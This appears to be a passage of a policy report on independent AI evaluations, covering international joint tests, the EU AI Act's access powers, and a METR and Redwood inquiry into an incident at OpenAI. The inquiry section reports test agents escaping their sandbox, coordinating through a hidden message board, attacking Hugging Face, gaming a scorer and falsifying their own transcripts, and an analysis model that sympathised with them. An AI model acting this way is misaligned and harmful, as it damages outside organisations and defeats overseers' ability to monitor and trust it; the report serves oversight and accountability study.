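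In the third exercise, Kenya had some authority over the test's design but none over its infrastructure. Its institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, with tools for the agents to use. It also translated material into Kiswahili and annotated the results. Singapore ran the tasks on its own testing platform, supplied the annotation guides and led the analysis. Kenya brought a local concern into the test, but the reports describe no way for it to change the scoring or rerun the tasks on a newer model. Adan and colleagues count this as the weaker form of design authority.

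The scoring shows why the ability to rerun a test matters. An AI model scored the agents' behaviour, and human reviewers checked the scores. The model and the reviewers disagreed in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on which model did the scoring, and in most risk categories they disagreed most often for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Errors at that rate could reverse the result of a close comparison between two models. Kenyan reviewers could spot a bad score in Kiswahili, but the lead institute controlled the scoring tools. The records cannot show that this division caused the errors. In the second exercise, automated scoring was also poor for Japanese, disagreeing with human reviewers 18.9% of the time, even though Japan was one of the leads.

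A country's income does not fully explain whether it ran the models. Canada, a rich country, has no recorded runs in any exercise, and its work on translation and analysis resembled Kenya's early role. France contributed a cyber benchmark to the second exercise but has no recorded runs in it, then ran its own variations in the third. The EU AI Office ran cyber tests that others had designed, the reverse of what Kenya did.

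All of this evidence comes from documents that vary in detail. The pilot report names only its three leads, so seven of the 29 records contain no known role. "None recorded" means that a report did not mention any runs, and the reports may describe the leads' work more fully than everyone else's. The records also do not establish whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models, and the two may have agreed to specialise. Three researchers settled the coding by discussion and did not publish a measure of how often they had first disagreed. In Kenya's case, the reports strongly support the main finding that an institute can help to write a test without being able to run it. The finding is weaker evidence about regulators and developers, because another government controlled the platform and had no product of its own under test.

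### When a government runs the model itself

In the joint exercises, government institutes also ran some companies' models without using the companies' interfaces. In the second exercise, Singapore tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B on its own platform, called Moonshot. Both models have open weights, so anyone can download a copy. Adan and colleagues name the platform but not the machines it ran on, and Singapore may have rented them from a cloud company.

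When a tester holds a copy of a model, the model cannot change during the test, and the developer cannot withdraw it, limit the number of attempts or see the questions. The tester can also repeat the test months later. Singapore tested its copies with more than 6,000 translated prompts and found differences of up to 31 percentage points between the two models in Kiswahili. It could have made the same comparison through an API, but only while both companies kept the same versions online.

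Singapore could not have learned from a copy of the weights how a company trained the model, what its internal tests had found or which incidents its staff had seen. The copy would also lack the filters and monitoring used with the model in a commercial product. A government that tests only the weights may therefore overestimate the danger of the finished service or miss a fault in its safeguards.

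For a government to run a closed model itself, the developer has to hand over the weights or install them on government machines. It is unclear how often this has happened for testing. NIST's agreements make classified testing possible, and the framework's classified cyber benchmark gives the government a reason to run models itself, because every question sent to an ordinary company server would leave its control. The high-security storage that Axios described could be a government facility, which would give the government much of the authority over the infrastructure. It could equally be a locked-down part of the developer's own data centre, which would make the arrangement another hosted test with better access logs. The framework excludes open models, so it applies only to models that a government cannot download.

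Hosting models on government systems would also move the security risk there. The Congressional Research Service points out that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target, and a stolen copy of a frontier model would be a worse loss than a stolen report. Hosting would also be expensive. The credits that METR used in the Hugging Face investigation alone were worth about 4% of the US centre's annual budget, and a government hosting models itself would also have to buy machines and pay engineers to run them. Even then, it would still rely on the developer to deliver the version the developer actually meant to release.

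## The European Commission's power to evaluate models

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, can examine an AI model without the developer's consent. The EU's AI Act lets it demand information, test models and impose fines, and its AI Office has held these powers since 2 August 2026. They cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and include the large language models behind chatbots. Developers of the most powerful of these models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the risks.

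### Documents first, then the model

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission may request the technical documentation that developers must already keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

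Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for doing so. The Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, and the text does not require it to show that the information was insufficient. A developer could therefore resist a compliance evaluation by arguing that the information it had provided was sufficient, but that argument would be weaker against an investigation of systemic risk.

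A "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel may lead to an investigation of systemic risk. The panel has 60 members, as the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced in June, and most work in academia. A simple majority of members can issue an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. One third can authorise a request for information. The AI Office can also start an evaluation without an alert.

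The Commission may send its own staff or appoint independent experts, including members of the panel. It may request access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code is the human-written software used to train and run a model. An examiner would also need the model's weights to run it, and Article 92 does not mention them. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. The request must give reasons, set a deadline for access, and state the fines for failing to provide it.

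Those fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Act also refers to periodic penalty payments, which could grow for as long as a company refused to comply. But Uuk pointed out in the Future of Life Institute's comments that neither the Act nor the draft rules set out the grounds, procedure or maximum for these payments, and the final rules don't either. A rich developer with a valuable launch ahead might prefer to risk a single fine rather than comply.

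### The implementing regulation

Article 92 leaves the practical details to an implementing regulation, a form of secondary law that the Commission adopts. The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026, took comments until 9 April, and adopted the final text, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, on 20 July. The regulation has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

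| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of access | APIs, source code, weights, hosting infrastructure, system state, and all levels of access that employees have | The same list, but access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Logging | Commission may have the company "disable and remove" logs of its access | Commission may have the company "disable" them |
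| Experts' contracts | Those with the company, over the previous 12 months | Those with any provider, over at least the previous 12 months |
| Experts' interests | No declaration required | Declaration required |
| Company's say over experts | No formal way to object | May submit reasoned observations |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

Uuk read the draft as covering inspection of the system and the same access as the company's own employees, and that reading also holds for the final text. The Commission may modify the system's state during a test, for instance to see how the model behaves when a component changes. Companies must ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation.

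Industry groups wanted the Commission to have much less access. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer, communications and internet firms, called the draft's access powers unlimited and disproportionate. It wanted the Commission to rely on documents first, seek access to the model only as a last resort, and then start with API access. BSA (2026), a software association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected that the draft did not tie employee-level access to the purpose of an evaluation. PPC Land reports a similar objection from AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, which noted that the standard would vary from one company to the next. A company that kept most of its staff away from sensitive systems could then argue that the Commission was entitled to less access.

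The final text partly meets these objections by tying access to the objectives of the evaluation. It does not prioritise APIs. It also avoids the problem AI & Partners raised, because employee-level access is only one possibility among several, so a company's internal restrictions do not cap the Commission's access.

BSA also argued that controlled API access, joint testing or secure computing environments could fully achieve the AI Office's aims. METR's test of o3, which Uuk cites, casts doubt on the claim about APIs because METR could not rule out that the model was underperforming on purpose. BSA's argument from precedent is better. If the EU can demand a model's weights, governments with weaker security or hostile interests may demand them too, which would be harmful even if the weights proved useful to the Commission's examiners.

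### Where tests run and who can watch them

The regulation does not specify where an evaluation takes place. "Access to model weights" could mean a copy on the Commission's machines, or permission to work with the weights on the developer's. Access to the hosting infrastructure suggests that at least some tests will run on the servers that host the model. BSA pointed out that developers often offer models through other companies' cloud platforms and may lack the legal authority to give the Commission access. It asked for a separate procedure for dealing with the hosts, but the final text does not include one.

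The regulation also does not settle who operates the tools. A decision requesting access must specify the tools by which the company will provide it, but the company's engineers could still run them. When a company shares live information through an API, the Commission determines the method and duration, and may invite the company to propose alternatives. CCIA Europe had wanted the Commission to consult companies in every case.

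Logging was among the most disputed points. Uuk supported the power to switch it off because a developer that could watch the Commission's tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them. CCIA Europe replied that logs are part of the cybersecurity the Act itself requires of these companies. BSA added that without logs a developer could not verify that examiners had used its code or weights only for the stated purpose, and suggested a logging protocol agreed by both sides. The Commission kept the power but limited it to what the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require.

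Both sides have a point, and the power may be difficult to use. Software at several levels of the developer's server may record the data passing through the server. An examiner would have to inspect the server to confirm that all recording was off, and might need the developer's engineers to explain where to look. A shared log that neither side could alter would address BSA's concern about misuse, but it would still reveal the test questions if the developer could read it.

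The regulation is more useful on speed, because it lets the Commission set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before a reply) and throughput (how much the system can process in a given time). The Commission could use these to prevent a company from allowing only 50 attempts at a task when the test needs 300. The regulation does not specify who pays for the computing.

Each decision sets a deadline for the company to provide access, and the company can request an extension before the deadline passes. The regulation sets no minimum length of access. Uuk had recommended periods that reflect the model's complexity and risk, with the option to extend them, but the final text leaves the length to individual decisions, so the Commission could require three months or only a week. Uuk also wanted the text to name versions of the model without safety measures, as well as the version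 with its guardrails in place. The regulation does not name them, though its wording is probably broad enough to cover any such version that a company already has, and a company might dispute whether it has to make one.

### The independence of appointed experts

When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, personnel or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and the expert's earlier work for the Commission. The expert must declare interests and stay independent throughout the appointment.

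None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. Uuk contrasted this with the European Medicines Agency, which bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. Uuk also objected that the criteria leave out research funding, seats on advisory boards and arrangements for computing access. Free credits from an AI company might count as shared "resources", but the regulation does not define the word. The regulation also does not stop an expert from taking a job with a developer soon after evaluating its model. Uuk had proposed a 12-month ban, since an expert hoping for such a job could write a softer report.

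The declaration of interests improves on the draft. It follows the Commission's 2025 rules for the scientific panel, under which the public should be able to read panel members' declarations. The new regulation doesn't expressly extend this access to declarations by experts from outside the panel, so the public may not be able to check their ties.

CCIA Europe worried instead that one expert might evaluate several competitors and leak trade secrets between them, and that a panel member who had helped to raise an alert might then be appointed to investigate it. The final text still allows both kinds of appointment. A company may now submit observations about an expert's independence or qualifications, but the Commission decides how to respond. It may end an appointment on that basis only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the criteria. Without such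 a threshold, a developer could use objections to remove a strict examiner, or at least delay the work.

### The Code of Practice and evaluators hired by the company

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, is a voluntary framework that companies can use to comply with the Act. PPC Land reports that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that committed to it and that Meta declined. Its provisions on outside evaluators apply to those the developer itself brings in. According to BSA, a signatory may give them access through an API, on its own premises or on secure hardware, and does not have to give them the weights.

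While the Code was still a draft, a CCIA policy manager complained to Euronews (2025) of "burdensome external risk assessments". A year later, BSA said the implementing regulation should follow the Code's terms.

An outside evaluator under the Code helps the developer assess its own risks, on terms both must accept. The Commission, by contrast, chooses its own examiners and can set their access through a binding decision backed by fines. It can also ask questions that the developer would not have paid anyone to ask. But evaluators under the Code may get access to a model sooner, because a company can invite them before release without a legal dispute over whether the model is covered.

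The Commission may come to rely on these private evaluations. It cannot test every version of every model, and after reading a good external report it might decide that a company's documents are sufficient. Its assessment would then have the same limits as the private test, including any that the company set in the contract.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients, along with more than 30 other providers, and says the Commission did not publish the full list.

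Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the AI Office's formal requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. That summer, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incidents. Citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Constantin reports that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent the formal requests.

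On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected EU-based organisations.

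A formal investigation of this kind could end in a fine but would not necessarily involve testing a model. The implementing regulation lets the Commission use its powers under Articles 91 and 92 before it opens formal proceedings. So far, it has publicly confirmed only requests for information in these two cases. If the Act covers these models and the Commission finds the replies insufficient, it will have met the condition in Article 92 for a compliance evaluation.

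### The research exemption

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover them. It exempts AI models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. An explanatory recital in the Act's preamble adds that the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used "before their placing on the market" solely for research, development and prototyping. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) quotes the recital in full.

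According to Huxiu's commentary, a provider is a company that places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. The duties to document the model, test it, secure it and report serious incidents may therefore not yet apply while the model is still in internal testing, however dangerous it is. The commentary attributes this gap to a law written with finished models in mind.

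The same recital also weakens the argument, because companies must comply with the Act once such a model goes on the market. If a company later released a model that had escaped during testing, the Commission could ask how the company had assessed and reduced the risks the escape revealed. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption gives more protection to a model the company never releases. The Commission could still question the company about its released models, but it might have no right to examine the one that caused the damage.

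The implementing regulation cannot settle whether the Commission's powers apply before a model is released, because it cannot extend the Act. It does allow interim measures that prevent a model "from being made available on the market" if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence of an infringement. This could mean that the Commission can act before a release, or that it can stop further distribution of a model already on sale. CCIA Europe argued that the Act grants no such power over models. Until the Commission or a court decides the matter, the Commission's right to examine a model is probably weakest in the weeks before release, when METR and the government institutes do much of their testing by agreement.

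### What legal compulsion leaves in place

For a model that the Act covers, the Commission depends much less than METR on the developer's goodwill. It does not need an invitation, so it does not have to worry about not being invited back after a harsh report. It can choose its own experts and set the date when access begins. A company may mark material as confidential, but in formal proceedings the Commission rules on the claim and can disclose the material over the company's objection if it gives reasons. The Commission does not have to publish the results of an evaluation. Uuk had asked for public summaries, but the final text does not require them.

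OpenAI would risk a fine if it gave the Commission a misleading or incomplete answer under Article 91, whereas METR had to take the company's checklist answers on trust. The risk of a fine should discourage deliberate deception and make companies search their records more carefully. It helps less with innocent omissions, which may go unnoticed.

The Commission also has few people for the work. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in 2026, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. With more than 30 companies answering its first requests, the office has little more than one AI safety employee per company.

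Examiners will also need the company's engineers to help them understand what they find. The regulation can give examiners the same access as employees, but neither the regulation nor Articles 91 and 92 expressly entitle them to question particular employees. They can demand written information and raise questions in a structured dialogue, but the company may decide whom to send.

Uuk proposed that until August 2028 people should be able to come straight from AI companies to evaluate models for the Commission, because examiners who had built such systems would need less explanation. Stricter rules on past ties would apply after that. Examiners from AI companies could question an engineer's account on technical grounds, though some would be examining the work of former colleagues.

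## The METR and Redwood investigation inside OpenAI, July to August 2026

In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research conducted an investigation at OpenAI that produced the fullest public record so far of outsiders working through a developer's own data. They worked by agreement with the company, without legal powers like the European Commission's. They published the problems they had with the data along with their findings, so readers can see how their conclusions changed as OpenAI supplied more data.

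### The incident

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI resumed tests of its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. About 1,200 discovered that they could leave notes for one another in an internal store of software packages, and used it as a message board. Some reached the internet, found Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed there, and posted them on the board. About 700 agents joined the attack that followed, which compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

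Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to its August technical report, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

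### What the investigators agreed to

OpenAI and the investigators settled the terms on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR. The third investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, is Redwood's chief scientist and worked on the inquiry as a METR contractor, according to METR. The three expected to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six. They worked unpaid and used about $400,000 in API credits from OpenAI.

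The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions. The first six were which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. These resemble questions that METR had earlier proposed for any inquiry of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

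OpenAI also set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the package store on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. The investigators had some outside evidence for the end date, because Hugging Face reported cutting the agents off that day, and the transcripts were consistent with this. Their remit did not include checking the start date. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI wiped an earlier message board. For the days between 26 June and 6 July, they had OpenAI's written assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

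The investigators could not query the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, as the company announced on 28 July (OpenAI, 2026). That was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken out of its test environment, but it ruled out experiments such as rerunning a task with different instructions to see whether the agents would have behaved better. The investigators could still read what the agents had done, but they depended on OpenAI's staff to extract the data for them.

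OpenAI could redact non-public information, but it promised at the outset that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work.

### Three visits

The investigators went to OpenAI three times, and had much more to read by the end than at the start:

| Visit | Agent transcripts | Message-board entries |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day |
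| 5–6 August | The same 285 | The same 1.2 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300, after OpenAI supplied 1,196 that partly overlapped with the first set | The same 1.2 million |

On their first visit, the METR and Redwood investigators interviewed about eight OpenAI researchers and repeatedly asked for broader data. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, they wrote that they could draw no confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had assembled the datasets or how complete the datasets were. Two days later they proposed that OpenAI provide a wider set of data that would show whether they had seen all the relevant activity. They also offered to continue with the existing data if they could describe its limits clearly. OpenAI chose that option because the wider set would have taken substantial extra time to assemble.

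During the second visit, the investigators learned how OpenAI had selected the 285 transcripts. They also decoded many of the files on the board and began matching messages to the agents that wrote them. This was hard because the transcripts did not record when each action took place, and OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct the times. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had happened to check the clock, and estimated the times in between. They tested a later version of this method on about 139,000 known times, hiding each one and predicting it from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and the largest was about nine hours. They also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions they had picked, which was much less work for OpenAI than retrieving the times of all the actions. The estimates for those 20 were accurate to within a few minutes.

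After that visit they understood fairly well how the agents had reasoned about the ethics of the attack, but they were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. They resolved much of that uncertainty on the third visit. Until then they had thought "PHASEONE", which appeared all over the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. The fuller transcripts showed that it was an agent's name, and that a later agent with a similar name had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. They also discovered that agents had altered parts of the record, leaving false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Greenblatt wrote that they reached a decent understanding of many of these findings only on the final day of the third visit. If the inquiry had ended after the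 two planned days, its report would have lacked most of its main findings.

METR's findings also changed the accepted account of the motive. In July, OpenAI had said the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test solutions. METR reported that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* used this finding to correct the publication's earlier coverage.

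The evidence that the agents already had the flags is stronger than the evidence for how common each motive was. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, an AI classifier marked 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to pick one main motive per agent, it put about 60% in the first group and 30% in the second. The investigators had no time to inspect these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes agents that kept attacking days after they had found the flag. This is only partly independent confirmation, because the inquiry had informed OpenAI's analysis.

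### Testing whether the data were complete

The investigators could use the message board to estimate how much of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. An agent had written each message, so if the transcripts were complete, a search through them should find the author of any message. The share of randomly picked messages with a traceable author is therefore an estimate of how complete the transcripts are. The method works because OpenAI had copied the board directly from storage but had chosen the transcripts by a search. Financial auditors similarly compare a client's ledger with records from elsewhere, although here both records came from OpenAI.

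On the second visit, the investigators had an AI agent draw 100 random messages and look for their authors in the 285 transcripts. They excluded files from the sample because agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries, so a few large files could have dominated it. Of the 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. The search identified the author for 3 of those 15, or 20%.

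Only three of the 15 sampled messages were traceable to the transcripts. With a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of messages about the attack that the transcripts covered runs from roughly 4% to 48%. If the true share were 4%, a sample of 15 would include three or more traceable messages about one time in 40. If it were 48%, the sample would include three or fewer about as rarely. Even the upper end is below half, which fits the warning in the investigators' second draft that they probably had only a minority of the activity related to the attack.

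That interval allows for chance in the draw, but it assumes that the search found every author present in the transcripts. When OpenAI searched the same transcripts in more detail, it matched 6 of the 15 messages to their authors, twice as many as the first search had. With 6 out of 15, the estimate is 40% and the interval runs from about 16% to 68%, so it no longer shows that the investigators had less than half.

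OpenAI then repeated the test with more messages. It drew 2,000 at random, kept around 300 that were very clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them to the 285 transcripts. A sample of that size gives an interval of only about 20% to 30%. This search probably also missed some authors, and METR describes the result as coverage of roughly 30%. OpenAI's original selection therefore left out about 70% of the messages about the attack.

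The true figure may have been somewhat lower. In the first count, the investigators decided whether a message concerned the attack partly from which agents wrote or read it. A message without a traceable author or reader would have been harder to recognise, so they may have left some of the missing activity out of the count.

OpenAI reported the 30% figure to the investigators on 12 August and invited them back in the same message to study a more complete set. This is evidence of good faith, because the company's own work showed how poor its first selection was. It had also made that selection innocently enough, by searching for signs of intrusion. A regulator with the power to demand every relevant transcript might have received the same 285 from an equally honest company, and would have needed a similar test to notice that others were missing.

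For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler search, retrieving every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location in the package store. This returned 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider can easily work out what such a search would include. The earlier search had relied on a list of intrusion signs, and METR left some of them out of its report because they named outside services not yet publicly connected to the incident.

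The investigators then repeated the test using about 1,300 transcripts and 100 random messages from the same week, on any subject. They found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages. For six more, they found the likely author but not the action, mostly because the transcript had ended early or lost a section when the agent's software environment restarted. They could not explain the remaining message.

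| Test | Messages | Traced | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 transcripts, investigators' count | 15 | 3 | 20% | 4–48% |
| 285 transcripts, OpenAI's recheck | 15 | 6 | 40% | 16–68% |
| 285 transcripts, OpenAI's larger sample | About 300 | About 75 | 25% | 20–30% |
| 1,300 transcripts, author found | 100 | 99 | 99% | 95–100% |
| 1,300 transcripts, exact action found | 100 | 93 | 93% | 86–97% |

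METR concluded from these results that the agents in the final set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. The first claim is slightly stronger than a sample of 100 can support, because the lower end of the interval is just under 95%. A separate estimate that restarts had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board gives some support to the second. Readers can't fully check that estimate, because OpenAI redacted part of the method.

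The test measures coverage of the board and provides little evidence about agents that never used it. An agent that attacked Hugging Face on its own would be missing from both the messages and the final set of transcripts. Because the test counts messages, it could also easily miss an agent that wrote only one or two. Agents had other channels too. OpenAI estimated that this board carried at least 95% of their unauthorised communication through the package store. The investigators found that estimate plausible but did not examine it carefully. Their scans of the transcripts suggested that only a small minority of the messages went through outside services.

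The investigators' copy of the board may have been incomplete. Of the roughly 20 million entries in that part of the store, it included only the 1.2 million that began with the two letters agents used to mark their messages. The investigators checked a sample of the rest with an OpenAI researcher and saw no sign of deliberate communication. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that ran the store and could probably have deleted messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that they had, because the deletion attempts they saw had failed and the agents had little reason to try.

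### An OpenAI model as the reader

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain about a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years to read full-time. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, although other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

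These analysis agents searched the full set twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. For every stretch of transcript, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then studied the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators checked excerpts by hand where they could. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for some searches the investigators didn't have time to read much of it.

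OpenAI's settings largely determined how fast the investigators could work. The model's cybersecurity filters hindered them at first, until OpenAI provided a version without the filters. OpenAI also raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. With the original limit, they could have run far fewer searches on the larger set.

The first of METR's three reasons for caution about the results was that analysis agents made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

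METR also found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning. METR warned that the anecdotes in its report might therefore be too charitable to the agents or exaggerate how impressive they were.

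The third possibility was that the model had lied. The investigators noticed no instance of this but were not confident they would have caught one. Greenblatt later wrote that they had no strong reason to expect the model to sabotage their work. The tendency to sympathise is worrying even without intent to deceive, because it could bias many readings in the same direction, which a larger sample would not correct.

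The problem matters more for claims that something did not happen, which are much harder to check because they rely on the model having missed nothing. If an analysis agent reports that a particular agent wrote a certain message, a person can check the transcript. The searches found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so. But an earlier search for deception had missed the altered records, and a later search designed to find them still missed several cases. The low count of agents that considered alerting a human is therefore weaker evidence than the count of agents that joined the attack.

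In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) treated the inquiry as a real-world test of whether people can rely on AI to counter AI, and judged that it fell short. That verdict seems too harsh. METR considered a similar inquiry completely infeasible in the time available without AI help, and the analysis agents' bias did not stop METR from publishing very unflattering findings about the attackers. But the arrangement did have a weakness, because OpenAI supplied both the records and the model that read them.

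A model from another company might have had different blind spots, but using it would ordinarily have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor. Running an open-weight model on a machine inside OpenAI would have avoided that. Even a weaker second model could have been useful, because the investigators could have focused their own reading on passages where the two models disagreed.

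### Redactions and the wish to be invited back

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. Citing its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details about how it had trained and used the research model. METR marked the important gaps in the text and stated at the top that, apart from these, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Marking the gaps tells readers more than silent editing would, but they still have to rely on METR's judgment of what was important.

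OpenAI's comments went beyond redactions, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR said that concern about future cooperation with companies affected its judgement calls during this process, although it stood by its substantive conclusions.

That assurance is believable for the main findings, since METR published evidence that embarrassed OpenAI and a long account of the faults in its own work. It is less reassuring about emphasis and tone, where small concessions would be hardest to spot. For example, the report describes OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and the exercise as an excellent precedent, and an outsider can't tell how much of this is diplomacy. Comparing the private drafts with the published text could show this, but the drafts aren't public.

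OpenAI describes the inquiry as independent. Some readers objected that OpenAI should not use that word when it can redact the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back. The definition by Adan and colleagues supports this objection, because it requires that evaluators can run and repeat their own tests and continue their work over time. The investigators could do neither without OpenAI's permission. They interpreted the evidence themselves, however, and nothing in the published record suggests that OpenAI dictated a finding.

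### Narrow scope and little time

Critics complained mainly about what the inquiry left out. The investigators had no mandate to examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat were also out of scope. The seven questions were almost entirely about the agents, and none covered how the company had dealt with the warning signs.

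There had been several early warning signs. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the package store to communicate, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI disclosed these facts itself and conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It had hired CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, as an adviser to validate key findings. But METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its contents.

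The investigation's end date excluded another serious episode. Between 13 and 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's own systems and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Platformer pointed out that nobody outside the company knew what happened next, because the investigation did not cover it and OpenAI wrote little about it. With that much access, the agents might have been able to tamper with logs in ways they had tried earlier without success. A regulator could have set the dates itself and included that week.

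In answer to the seventh question, which OpenAI had added and which could look like an attempt to blame the benchmark, METR concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into through the specified weakness. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. METR also noted that the instructions had clearly told the agents to use only the intended weakness. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, observed that OpenAI's own report omitted the exact prompt.

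Three people working for six days could not follow up on everything they found. Because they did much of their writing away from OpenAI's offices, they could not go back to the data to settle small doubts. METR admitted that the investigators had lost track of which agent produced one quotation and no longer remembered some searches from the first visit. They never reran some early analyses on the full set of transcripts.

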